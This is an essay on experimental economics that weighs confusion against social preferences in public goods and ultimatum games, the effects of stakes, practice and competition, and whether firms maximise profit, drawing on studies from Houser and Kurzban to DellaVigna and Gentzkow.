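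In the ultimatum game, very risk-averse subjects made higher offers, and so did subjects who made a common mistake called probability matching. If a light is red at random 70 per cent of the time, always guessing red is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess red on 70 per cent of trials, and are right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Part of the apparent generosity in these offers is therefore probably caution or poor handling of odds.

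### Contributions to computers

The two explanations conflict most directly in the public goods experiment. Contributions usually decline, which could be because conditional cooperators lose patience with free riders, or because people misunderstand the rules at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared groups of four people with groups of one person and three computers. Each person received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token in the common fund paid half a cent to each member. Subjects in the computer groups knew that their partners were computers, whose contributions were fixed in advance. In these groups, contributing could not benefit another person or change what the computers contributed.

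People contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens to human groups and 28.6 per cent to computer groups. Houser and Kurzban concluded that confusion explains about half of all contributions. Contributions fell between the first round and the last, from 62 to 51 per cent in human groups and from 46 to 14 per cent in computer groups, so Houser and Kurzban attributed the whole decline to people becoming less confused.

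This inference assumes that people were equally confused in both kinds of group. If so, contributions due to social motives grew from 16 per cent of tokens in the first round to 37 per cent in the last, which is odd if free riders discourage others from contributing. Subjects with computer partners may have learned faster. Houser and Kurzban say that the incentives may have been easier to see with computers, in which case their method understates confusion in human groups. The method could also overstate confusion, if some subjects contributed to avoid seeming greedy to the experimenters.

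In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2022) asked 845 people how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by their partners, once with human partners and once with computers that chose at random. They contributed on average 34 per cent of their tokens with humans and 30 per cent with computers. About 76 per cent gave more to humans when the humans gave more, and 69 per cent did the same with computers. Only 7 per cent cooperated conditionally with humans and contributed nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would do.

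Some subjects may have cooperated with computers out of habit rather than confusion. Burton-Chellew and colleagues accept this, but reply that the same habit could also lead people to cooperate in one-off games with anonymous strangers. If so, the experiments would not show how much people want to help those strangers.

Others have disputed how much confusion remains after better instruction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave subjects more training and found that they contributed significantly more to humans than to computers. At most 4 per cent failed a question about which contribution would earn them the most. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 per cent of subjects in one of the two experiments failed a question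 about whether a player's most profitable contribution in a given round depends on what the others contribute. It does not depend on that, and somebody who understood the game should have answered both questions correctly.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, and that even trained subjects gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is good advice for future experiments, but it doesn't help interpret the many earlier ones that used less training.

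Computer partners are themselves odd, since subjects may wonder who collects the computers' earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek (2020), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*, avoided this by using only human groups. In one treatment, subjects stated how much they would contribute for different averages of three random numbers, which were unrelated to anyone's contributions. They still contributed more when the numbers were higher. Comparing this with other treatments, Katuščák and Miklánek attributed about two thirds of conditional cooperation to factors such as confusion and the pull of numbers people had just seen. Inequality aversion explained a quarter and conformity a tenth.

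The best evidence that some conditional cooperators understand the game comes from *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022). They changed the payoffs so that contributing something was profitable. In one of their games, a player earns the most by contributing 7 of her 20 tokens, whatever the others do. If the others contribute 3 on average, matching them leaves everyone worse off than contributing 7. A confused person who copies the average would still contribute 3. Someone who understands the game and wants to do her share would contribute 7, and would contribute 15 if the others averaged 15. About a quarter of subjects matched the others almost exactly in the standard game, and when the payoffs changed, most of these subjects behaved like the person who understands the game.

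It is also unclear why contributions decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, varied the information subjects received after each round. Contributions fell most when subjects could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others had contributed, which suggests that they were learning which choices earned them more. However, *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one in which subjects had limited information, and found that simple learning could not produce the usual decline.

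### Telling tastes from errors

Rejections in the ultimatum game are the clearest case of a departure that reflects a preference. One reason is how much money they cost the responder. The economist Larry Samuelson (2004) discusses such costs in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* as a way of judging how badly a theory has failed. A theory of maximisation has hardly failed if people miss the maximum by a cent. In the two-bidder auction described earlier, a risk-neutral bidder with a value of 0.9 should bid 0.45. If she bids 0.50 instead, her expected gain falls only from 0.405 to 0.400, so even a large departure from the equilibrium bid is little evidence of what she wants. A responder who rejects an offer loses all of it, whatever she believes about other players.

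Unselfish choices can also be consistent, which is another reason to speak of preferences. James Andreoni and John Miller varied how much the recipient gained for each dollar a dictator gave up, sometimes more than a dollar and sometimes less. Samuelson reports that most dictators chose as if they had stable preferences, a pattern that random errors would not produce. Cox and Sadiraj note that some later studies have challenged this conclusion.

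It is less certain what the preferences are about. When Stahl and Haruvy described the ultimatum game in words, 23 per cent of proposers made the most selfish offer available, and responders accepted 49 per cent of those offers. When they presented the same moves and payoffs as a game tree, the figures were 69 and 96 per cent. They argue that the verbal description suggests a social situation, with its own norms. Responders in both versions almost certainly knew that some money is more than none, so the difference in acceptance probably reflects how they saw the offer. A responder may therefore be acting on a real preference that different instructions would not have brought out.

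No plausible taste explains the high numbers in the guessing game or the delays in the fixed-total centipede game, so they are errors, or reasonable replies to errors that players expect from others. Ultimatum offers and contributions to a common fund both reflect a mix of taste, caution and miscalculation, though the proportions are still disputed for contributions. Economists who use those contributions to estimate how much people care about others will mistake some confusion for kindness unless they have a comparison, such as a group that plays with computers.

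## Do higher stakes, practice or competition restore the prediction?

People who give tokens to a computer are probably making a mistake, and mistakes should become rarer when more money is at stake or when people have had practice. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, expects most departures from money-maximising play to shrink in this way. He writes that a Nash equilibrium calculated from money payoffs predicts behaviour rather well most of the time when the problem is simple and clearly presented, the pay is adequate, and subjects have ample time to learn by trial and error.

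Binmore accepts that most people make small sacrifices for strangers and that a few sometimes make large ones. But he thinks that people new to an experiment follow habits from daily life, where they meet the same people again and can punish a cheat, rather than maximise anything. One of his examples is a public goods experiment that the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran among the Orma, an East African people. Her assistants immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the Swahili name for village collections for projects such as schools, and the Orma contributed generously. Binmore expects such habits to give way, after enough rounds, to whatever pays best in the experiment.

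The ultimatum game is a good place to test these conditions because the responder's problem is so simple that only the pay and the amount of practice can be improved.

### Higher stakes

Rejecting an offer of 10 per cent costs a responder 10 dollars if the sum is 100 dollars, and 1,000 dollars if it is 10,000. A responder who would pay at most 50 dollars to punish the proposer rejects the first offer and accepts the second. But her anger may grow with the sum. If she would give up as much as 15 per cent of any sum to punish the proposer, she rejects both offers.

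Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, tested the effects of stakes and practice in the Slovak Republic with sums of 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Each subject played ten rounds in the same role, with a new anonymous partner each round. In the first round, the stakes made no significant difference to offers or rejections. Over all ten rounds, responders rejected 17 per cent of offers at the lowest stakes, 12 per cent at the middle stakes and 9 per cent at the highest. The difference was larger among offers of similar size. Responders rejected 24, 12.5 and 5 per cent of offers between 40 and 44.5 per cent of the sum.

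In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), List, Hoffman and colleagues tested a much wider range of stakes, from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about 0.41 to 410 dollars). They ran the experiment in villages in north-east India, where they could afford these sums, and designed it to encourage low offers. According to the blog post *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes, roughly a year's income. At the next level down, about a month's income, they still rejected more than a quarter.

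One rejection among 24 responders gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were 10 per cent, 24 responders would produce one rejection or none about 29 per cent of the time. But rejections clearly become much rarer when the sum is a year's income. This supports Binmore less than it seems to, because many people turned down a share of a month's income. If pay is "adequate" only above that level, hardly any laboratory experiments have paid enough, and the ones he cites in his favour have not.

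Higher stakes have little effect on the share of the money that people offer. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons of low and high stakes from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered almost the same share at high stakes as at low ones, with a difference of 0.017 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14). Dictators gave slightly less at high stakes, by 0.145 standard deviations, which is a fall of between three and four percentage points if the standard deviation of gifts is about 25 per cent of the sum.

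Most of these experiments used modest sums. The median high stake was 100 dollars in the ultimatum game and only 20 in the dictator game. The effect on dictators seemed to grow with the difference in stakes, and Larney and colleagues' estimates imply a fall of 0.44 standard deviations when the sum is a hundred times as large. But that estimate comes from only 18 comparisons, and the difference in effect between the two games could be due to chance.

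Rejections can fall without a change in offers if proposers don't know that responders would now accept less. In the earlier example, the responder's rejection threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4 of the sum, and the most profitable offer was 0.4. If higher stakes lower the top of this range to 0.2, a proposer who knows this offers 0.2 and keeps 0.8, but one who doesn't know still offers 0.4. The responder accepts, so the proposer never finds out that he could have offered less. In the Slovak experiment, proposers at the higher stakes lowered their offers only slowly, as they gained experience.

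Caution may also keep offers up. Larney and colleagues suggest that proposers have more to lose from a rejection when the sum is large, and that this offsets the temptation to keep more. So the steady offers in the ultimatum game are not evidence that generosity survives high stakes. Gifts in the dictator game are better evidence, because dictators face the same temptation but the recipient cannot refuse.

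*Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* describes an experiment in which two wealthy donors gave 10,000 dollars to each of 200 people in seven countries, with almost no conditions. On average, the recipients spent more than 6,400 dollars on purchases that benefited others, including nearly 1,700 on donations to charity. The researchers asked half of them to report their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and the two groups were about equally generous. Recipients could choose whom to help and could share in some of the benefits, so the 6,400 dollars are not comparable with a gift in a dictator experiment. The donations to charity, about 17 per cent of the money, are closer to a gift to a stranger.

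*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* found a similar share. Subjects decided what share of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. They promised a smaller share of a large prize than of a small one, but still promised about 20 per cent of 1,000 euros, about a month's salary for people their age. As the prize grew, the number who promised half hardly changed, while the number who promised everything fell to zero. Promising money one will probably never win is easier than handing it over, so 20 per cent may be more than they would actually give.

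Thaler and two colleagues (2012) studied even larger sums on the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot, which averaged over 20,000 dollars. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing therefore never pays less than splitting, yet contestants chose to split surprisingly often. Thaler and his colleagues suggest that even a large sum can seem small to people who have just seen larger ones. But the contestants had met and were on television, so some may have been protecting their reputations.

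The method of payment can matter as much as the amount. In a standard dictator experiment, half the subjects divide money and the other half only receive it. In an interactive version, everyone gives to one person and receives from another. Suppose each subject who divides money starts with 100 dollars. A dictator who keeps everything in the standard version leaves the recipient with nothing. If everyone keeps everything in the interactive version, they all finish with 100 dollars, so a person who wants equality may well give nothing.

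Grech, Nax and Soos (2022), in *Incentivization matters*, checked which version of the dictator game each study in Engel's meta-analysis had used, and corrected errors in his data. Subjects gave about 5 percentage points less in interactive versions. Once Grech and colleagues accounted for these differences, financial incentives lowered giving by 3.4 percentage points. Engel had estimated a 1-point drop, which was not statistically significant. The average dictator gave 28 per cent, so financial incentives close only a small part of the gap between actual giving and the zero expected from a selfish player.

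### Practice

In 1991, Alvin Roth and colleagues compared repeated ultimatum games in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Practice did not bring players closer to the subgame-perfect equilibrium for money-maximisers in any city. Instead, behaviour differed more between the cities as players gained experience.

Binmore's explanation doesn't require players to care about fairness. Any division of the money is a Nash equilibrium of the ultimatum game, because a proposer who expects the responder to reject less than a given amount does best to offer that amount. If a habit of equal sharing leads players to one of these equilibria, they have little reason to leave it.

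*Ken Binmore* (Andreozzi, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which proposers can split four euros equally or keep three and offer one. Suppose that 90 per cent of proposers offer the equal split and 90 per cent of responders would reject the low offer. A proposer who makes the low offer gets three euros one time in ten, or 0.30 on average, which is 1.70 less than the certain two euros from an equal split. A responder who rejects low offers gives up one euro each time, but she receives such an offer in only one game in ten, so she loses 0.10 on average.

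The proposer thus has 17 times as much to gain as the responder from learning the better choice. Low offers may disappear before many responders have learned to accept them, and responders then lose no money by being willing to reject them. Proposers earn more on average from equal offers as long as more than a third of responders would reject the low offer. Players who learn only from their own earnings can therefore stay at the equal split indefinitely.

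This explains why offers stay high, but it explains rejections less well. In a Nash equilibrium with money payoffs, a responder may plan to reject offers she never receives, but she accepts any positive offer she actually receives. Slonim and Roth's responders rejected positive offers throughout the ten rounds, with no general decline.

Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, provide stronger evidence, using data from seven papers on ultimatum games played repeatedly with strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to accept high offers but also more likely to reject low ones, whereas people learning to take the money would become more willing to accept low offers. Responders were also less likely to accept a given offer if the previous one had been larger. Cooper and Dutcher conclude that the data fit a preference for reciprocity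 better than they fit learning.

The public goods experiment seems to support Binmore better. He cites two surveys, by John Ledyard and David Sally, as evidence that about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing. But a conditional cooperator whose partners have stopped contributing also contributes nothing, just like someone who maximises money, and we can't distinguish the two by the final round alone.

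When experimenters put subjects into new groups after contributions have fallen almost to zero, many people begin contributing again, and then contributions fall once more. People who had stopped only because they learned that contributing loses money would have no reason to resume, but conditional cooperators would, since their new partners may be more generous. In Binmore's defence, Andreozzi suggests that players who contribute only in the first few rounds lose very little money, so they have only a weak incentive to stop.

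Andreozzi and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations by asking subjects in every round, not only at the start, how much they would contribute for each possible contribution by the others. Most were conditional cooperators in the early rounds, but by the tenth about 60 per cent said they would keep all their tokens whatever the others contributed. This is evidence that learning matters, although people whose partners have let them down several times may give selfish answers out of annoyance.

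Practice can also take players further from the selfish prediction. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment with punishment, described earlier, subjects learned to cooperate over about ten rounds. Binmore replies that a little anger is enough to explain this result. In a model by Jakub Steiner, players punish only the worst free rider and share the small cost, so everyone contributes to avoid being the worst.

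Binmore makes a similar argument about gift exchange, in which workers reward generous employers with more effort. In his model, a worker and employer earn 0.9 each if the wage and effort are both high, and 0.1 each if the wage is low. A worker who takes a high wage and shirks earns 1, while the employer earns nothing. If one player in eight is a committed reciprocator, who cooperates until she sees anyone break the pattern, a selfish worker works hard until the last round, because shirking would gain him only 0.1 now and might lower his later wages.

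He finds some support for this in an experiment by Fehr, Gächter and Georg Kirchsteiger (1997). In 16 of the 26 cases in which a worker could return a favour in the final round, the worker made the smallest possible effort. Those workers had apparently been cooperating for strategic reasons. But in the other ten cases the worker did more than the minimum, even though no further reward could follow. Binmore's model also needs some people who really do reciprocate, for the others to imitate. So an economist who assumed that everyone maximised money would wrongly predict what even the selfish workers do in every round before the last.

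In McKelvey and Palfrey's original centipede game experiments, published in 1992, the total money grew each time a player continued. Players stopped immediately in only 37 of 662 games, although that is the subgame-perfect choice for money-maximisers. They tended to stop somewhat earlier as they gained experience, but play did not come close to the prediction within ten games. A player who wants money should stop one move before she expects her opponent to stop. If she learns that opponents usually stop at the fifth move, she should stop at the fourth, not the first. So even if everyone wants only money, learning moves play towards the equilibrium one step at a time.

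### Competition

Money-maximising predictions do best in markets, although the first market experiments seemed to show otherwise. *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002) describes how Edward Chamberlin gave each of his Harvard students a card with either a buyer's value or a seller's cost, and let them walk around the room and bargain in pairs. In 39 of 46 sessions, they made more trades than the theory of competitive markets predicts.

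To see how this can happen, suppose that four buyers value a good at 100, 80, 60 and 40 dollars, and four sellers have costs of 30, 50, 70 and 90. At any price between 60 and 70, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Their trades create a total gain of

(100 + 80) − (30 + 50) = 100 dollars.

But if people bargain in pairs, the buyer at 100 may meet the seller at 90, the buyer at 80 the seller at 70, the buyer at 60 the seller at 50, and the buyer at 40 the seller at 30. All four pairs can trade at a profit, but each trade creates only 10 dollars, for a total of 40.

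Vernon Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's experiment as a student, and in 1956 he ran his own version with two changes. Buyers and sellers called out their bids and offers for everyone to hear, a procedure called a double auction. He also repeated the market over several "trading days" with the same values and costs, so that people could learn. Prices and quantities moved close to the competitive prediction, which astonished him. He later found that six to eight traders were enough to produce this result.

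These markets meet Binmore's conditions of simplicity and practice. Pay mattered less, since Smith's first subjects traded for imaginary profits. But he later found that inexperienced subjects approached the prediction faster when the rewards were larger.

However, traders in these markets usually know only their own values or costs (the privacy condition described earlier). A person who would reject a 90/10 split can't tell when a trade divides the gains that way, so we can learn little from the results about whether she cares about fairness.

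Roth and colleagues' four-city experiment included a market in which several buyers submitted sealed bids for an object worth the same to all of them. The highest bidder earned the object's value minus her bid, and the others earned nothing. If the object is worth $10 and the highest rival bid is $5, a buyer can earn $4.95 by bidding $5.05, so bids rise until the seller gets almost everything. Although this equilibrium was visibly unequal, bids quickly reached it in all four cities. Experienced players in the ultimatum game still divided the money much more evenly. Slonim and Roth repeated the market at their three levels of stakes and found the same result at each.

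Competition among responders shifts money towards the proposer. Fehr and Charness describe a version of the ultimatum game in which several responders get the same offer, and one of those who accept, chosen at random, receives the offered share. Proposers make much more unequal offers than they do to a single responder, and responders reject far fewer of them.

The responders may care about fairness as much as before. When there is only one responder, her refusal of a 90/10 split always deprives the proposer of 90 dollars. If there are three other responders, each equally likely to accept or refuse, her refusal deprives the proposer of the money only one time in eight. Otherwise someone else takes the 10 dollars and the division is just as unequal. Theorists have proved that even people who strongly dislike inequality may then act exactly like selfish people.

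### Traders who choose at random

An experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) gives an even stronger reason not to infer motives from market results. They replaced the people in a double auction with computer programs that chose bids and offers at random. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no aim, no memory and no ability to learn. The only restriction was that they could not trade at a loss, so buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did.

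The market with four buyers and four sellers shows why. Suppose a seller is asking for 65 dollars. A buyer with a value of 100 who bids at random between 0 and 100 has a 35 per cent chance of reaching 65. A buyer with a value of 80 has a 19 per cent chance, and the other two can never bid that much. Buyers with high values therefore tend to trade first without trying to, and so do sellers with low costs, for the same reason. When something goes wrong, the loss is often small. If the buyer with a value of 60 takes the place of the buyer with a value of 80, the total gain falls from 100 dollars to 80.

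When Gode and Sunder removed the ban on trading at a loss, the markets became less efficient. The ban prevents losing trades that self-interested traders would avoid on their own, but it is a much weaker constraint than maximisation. A buyer who obeys it may still bid 99 dollars for a good she values at 100 when she could have bought it for 65.

Random traders reproduced human prices less well. Their prices varied much more and did not become steadier from one trading day to the next, because the programs had no memory. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average price may also be far from the competitive price unless supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Human traders come close to the competitive price in a wider range of markets. Traders' aims and ability to learn therefore seem to affect the price more than they affect how much of the possible gain the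 market achieves.

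## Do firms maximise profit?

Firms are the agents most likely to maximise money. A firm has no tastes of its own, and it goes bankrupt if it keeps losing money. Economists have two main arguments for assuming that firms maximise profit. The first is that owners who want different things can still agree that their firm should be worth as much as possible. The second is that competition drives out firms that earn less than they could.

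### What owners can agree on

The argument about owners goes back to the American economist Irving Fisher. Suppose two people own equal shares of a firm that can earn either 100,000 dollars now or 120,000 dollars in a year. One owner wants to spend money now and the other is saving for retirement, so they seem bound to disagree. But suppose that both can borrow and lend at 10 per cent. Then 120,000 dollars in a year is worth

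120,000 / 1.1 ≈ 109,091 dollars

now, and both owners should vote to wait. The impatient one can borrow against her 60,000 dollars and spend 54,545 today, instead of the 50,000 she would get from the quicker project. Economists call this a separation result, because the firm's choice of project no longer depends on when its owners want to spend.

If the impatient owner couldn't borrow, she would vote for the quicker project. When profits are uncertain, the result holds only if markets are complete, meaning that for every possible future circumstance, people can buy or sell a claim that pays a dollar if it occurs. An owner who dislikes a project's risks can then sell them.

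The firm must also be too small to affect prices. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, give the example of a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars. If lower prices cost the company $100 million, a shareholder who owns a millionth of it loses $100 but may save $500 on her next car. A shareholder who works for the company may prefer high wages to high profits.

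### Shareholders who care about harm to others

Hart and Zingales mainly object that shareholders have ethical concerns as well as financial ones. If someone would spend 100 dollars of her own money to prevent pollution that does 120 dollars' worth of damage, she may well want a company she partly owns to do the same.

Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 magazine article that executives should do what the owners want, which is generally to "make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. Shareholders can then spend the money on whatever causes they like. Hart and Zingales accept this argument for corporate donations, since shareholders can give to charity as well themselves. They reject it when a company makes its profit by doing harm that would cost shareholders more to undo than it would cost the company to avoid. For example, if Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of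 the kind used in mass killings, its shareholders could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more effective for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company chooses between a dirty and a clean method of production. Suppose the dirty method earns 100 million dollars and does 40 million dollars' worth of harm to other people, while the clean one earns 90 million and does no harm. The company's market value is higher if it uses the dirty method. A shareholder who owns one ten-thousandth of the company loses 1,000 dollars if it switches to the clean one. Hart and Zingales assume that, when she votes, she feels responsible for the same fraction of the harm, which is 4,000 dollars. She therefore votes for the clean method if she would give up more than 25 cents of her own money to prevent a dollar of harm to others.

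Defenders of profit maximisation reply that governments should deal with harms such as pollution. Hart and Zingales answer that the political process often works badly, and that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are hard to write into a regulation. They take more seriously the worry that managers will use ethics as an excuse to serve themselves. A manager whose firm earns too little can claim to have helped society, and owners will find that claim harder to check than a share price. Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on company policy, so that the owners choose how much profit to give up. This could work for a few large decisions, but managers also make thousands of small ones that no vote will cover.

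Some shareholders already behave as Hart and Zingales suggest. Their 2022 paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, notes that shareholders increasingly press companies on environmental and social issues, sometimes for actions that may lower market value.

### Does competition remove other firms?

Even if owners and managers want something besides profit, competition may prevent them from pursuing it. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their managers intended. Friedman's "as if" defence of profit maximisation relied partly on this argument. Alchian was more cautious, because a firm can survive without maximising profit if it does better than its rivals.

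Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Friedman's. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate and the firm fails when its capital runs out. Capital protects the firm against losses, but the owners do not receive the money that the firm keeps. An entrepreneur who maximises expected payments to the owners, with later payments counting for less, therefore lets the capital grow to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Eventually a run of losses uses up the capital and the firm fails.

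Suppose that each year a firm gains a million dollars with probability 2/3 and loses a million with probability 1/3, and that it never keeps more than 5 million. Five losses in a row will always bankrupt it. The chance of this in any five-year period is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, so it is certain to happen eventually. If the firm instead starts with 5 million and keeps all its gains, the chance that it ever goes bankrupt is 1 in 32. It could also pay a steady dividend and still have some chance of surviving forever, as long as the dividend was smaller than its average earnings.

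Such cautious firms can still attract investors. If the market rate of return is 10 per cent and a firm could earn 15, its entrepreneur can give up some profit and still pay investors their 10 per cent. Dutta and Radner prove that, even if new firms keep entering, firms that maximise profit eventually become a negligible fraction of the total. They find that the selection argument holds only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then never need to accept less than the highest return.

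Dutta and Radner's theorem refutes the claim that only profit maximisers can survive, but it is about the very long run. In the example, the firm that never keeps more than 5 million lasts 171 years on average. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting which firms are likely to fail in the next decade.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, obtained a result closer to Friedman's for firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If the owners are equally patient, firms that maximise profit drive out firms with consistently lower returns. But a less profitable firm can win if its owner is more patient. Suppose one firm returns 10 per cent a year and its owner values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, while another returns 8 per cent and its owner values next year's dollar at 95 cents. A dollar invested in the first firm becomes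 $1.10 next year, which its owner values today at 1.10 × 0.90 = $0.99. A dollar invested in the second becomes $1.08, which its owner values at 1.08 × 0.95 = $1.026. In Blume and Easley's model, the firm with the higher value survives, so the less profitable firm wins because its owner reinvests more.

Even when only profit maximisers survive, prices may not settle at the levels economists calculate for a market of such firms. As the most profitable firms grow, they produce more and their prices fall. Firms with a different technology may then become more profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which prices cycle for ever.

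Selection works less well once firms can raise money from investors. If all investors foresee profits correctly, they never finance a badly run firm, so competition has no such firms to remove. If they disagree, those with mistaken beliefs may grow richer and keep financing firms that don't maximise profit.

Large firms can also survive by hurting their rivals. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost and choose their outputs simultaneously, and the price is 12 minus total output. If one makes *q*₁ units and the other *q*₂, the first earns

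*q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂),

which is highest when *q*₁ = (12 − *q*₂)/2. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one of them makes 5 units instead, the price falls to 3, so it earns 15 and its rival earns 12. It has given up 1 to cost its rival 4. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls such behaviour spiteful and shows that it can help a firm outlast competitors that maximise profit.

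### Hiring a manager who wants something else

Owners who care only about profit may earn more if their manager has a different aim. In *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1985), Vickers gives the example of a firm that has a market to itself and a newcomer that is considering entering. If the newcomer enters, the established firm earns more by sharing the market than by starting a price war, so the newcomer expects it to share and enters. But if the established firm's manager is known to enjoy price wars, the newcomer stays out and the owners keep the whole market. If the owners made the decision themselves, their threat to start a price war would not be credible, just as the responder's threat to reject 10 dollars is not credible when she wants only money.

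Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 how owners can create such a manager through pay. In the market where price is 12 minus total output, suppose one firm gives its manager a bonus based on profit plus 3 for each unit sold. The owners reduce his salary by the bonus they expect to pay, so he costs them no more than before. He now maximises

*q*₁(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂) + 3*q*₁,

which is highest when *q*₁ = (15 − *q*₂)/2. The rival still maximises profit, so it makes (12 − *q*₁)/2. Both conditions hold when the manager makes 6 units and the rival makes 3. The price is 3, so the manager's firm earns 18 instead of 16, and its rival earns only 9.

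The firm gains because its rival cuts output from 4 units to 3, which the rival does only if it knows about the bonus. If the contract were secret, the rival would keep making 4 units. The manager would then make 5.5, the price would be 2.5, and his firm would earn 13.75, less than if he had maximised profit.

The rival's owners can offer the same bonus. The table shows the profits, with those of the first firm listed first.

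| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival also rewards output |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm rewards profit only** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **First firm also rewards output** | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

Each firm's owners earn more by rewarding their manager for output, whatever the other firm does, but if both firms do so, they earn 10 each instead of 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An economist who assumed that the managers maximised profit would predict that each firm makes 4 units, but each makes 5. The prediction would be wrong even though all the owners want only money.

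There is some evidence that companies use pay in this way. In 2006, the United States began requiring listed companies to disclose more about executive pay. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that after this change, firms with large market shares that competed on quantity added revenue-based pay to their chief executives' contracts. Spending on production rose in their markets and margins fell. In an earlier thesis, Bloomfield (2018) reported that smaller firms and firms that competed on price did not respond this way. That fits the theory, because an aggressive manager in a price-setting firm would provoke rivals into cutting prices. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) did not confirm the theory's predictions, but it came out before the disclosure rule, when rivals could see less of each other's contracts.

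### Pricing and management in real firms

Managers who aim at profit may still not know how to maximise it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, studied 73 American chains of food stores, drugstores and large general stores. Most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores, although local incomes and competition varied widely.

A chain that maximises profit should charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. If a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by *η* per cent, the most profitable price is *η*/(*η* − 1) times the cost of supplying one more unit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that *η* ranges from about 2.22 to 2.81 across most of a typical food chain's stores. The most profitable price is therefore 1.82 times cost at the low end of that range and 1.55 times cost at the high end, a difference of 17 per cent.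 The actual difference averaged 0.4 per cent. They estimated that the median food chain loses 16.1 million dollars a year, or 1.6 per cent of its revenue, by charging nearly the same prices in all its stores.

The profit-maximising model explained price differences between chains much better. Chains whose customers earned $10,000 more charged about 4.2 per cent more, roughly as the model predicts. Between two stores in the same chain, the same difference in income raised prices by less than half a per cent. When 114 stores changed owners, they switched almost at once to the new chain's prices, although their customers had hardly changed. An economist could therefore use the assumption to predict a chain's average prices, but not how prices vary between its stores.

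A chain that charges the same price in every branch may not be making a mistake. Customers might resent paying more than people do at another branch, and a chain committed to uniform prices can't easily start a local price war, so its rivals may keep their own prices higher. The explanations DellaVigna and Gentzkow heard most often from people in the industry were managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image, and they suspect that inertia matters more. They compare uniform pricing to other cases in which firms optimise some decisions and neglect others, such as rental companies that don't vary prices with a car's mileage and fracking companies that use unprofitable amounts of sand and water.

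The size of the loss is also uncertain. Kim and Navarrete (2026) found in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?* that some products within a food category have more uniform prices than others. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated the loss from products that many chains sell and scaled it up to cover the rest, so their estimate is too high if chains adjust the prices of other products more closely to local demand.

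A field experiment in India provides more direct evidence that firms miss profits they would like to have. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues recruited 17 textile firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants in total. Consultants examined every plant and recommended improvements, then spent four months helping 11 of the firms introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines regularly and keeping the factory floor tidy. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that defects fell by about half and productivity rose by 16.6 per cent within a year. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about 325,000 dollars per plant, in firms whose sales averaged 7.5 million dollars. According to the International Growth Centre's *Management delivers*, the average gain in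 one year exceeded the cost of the consulting.

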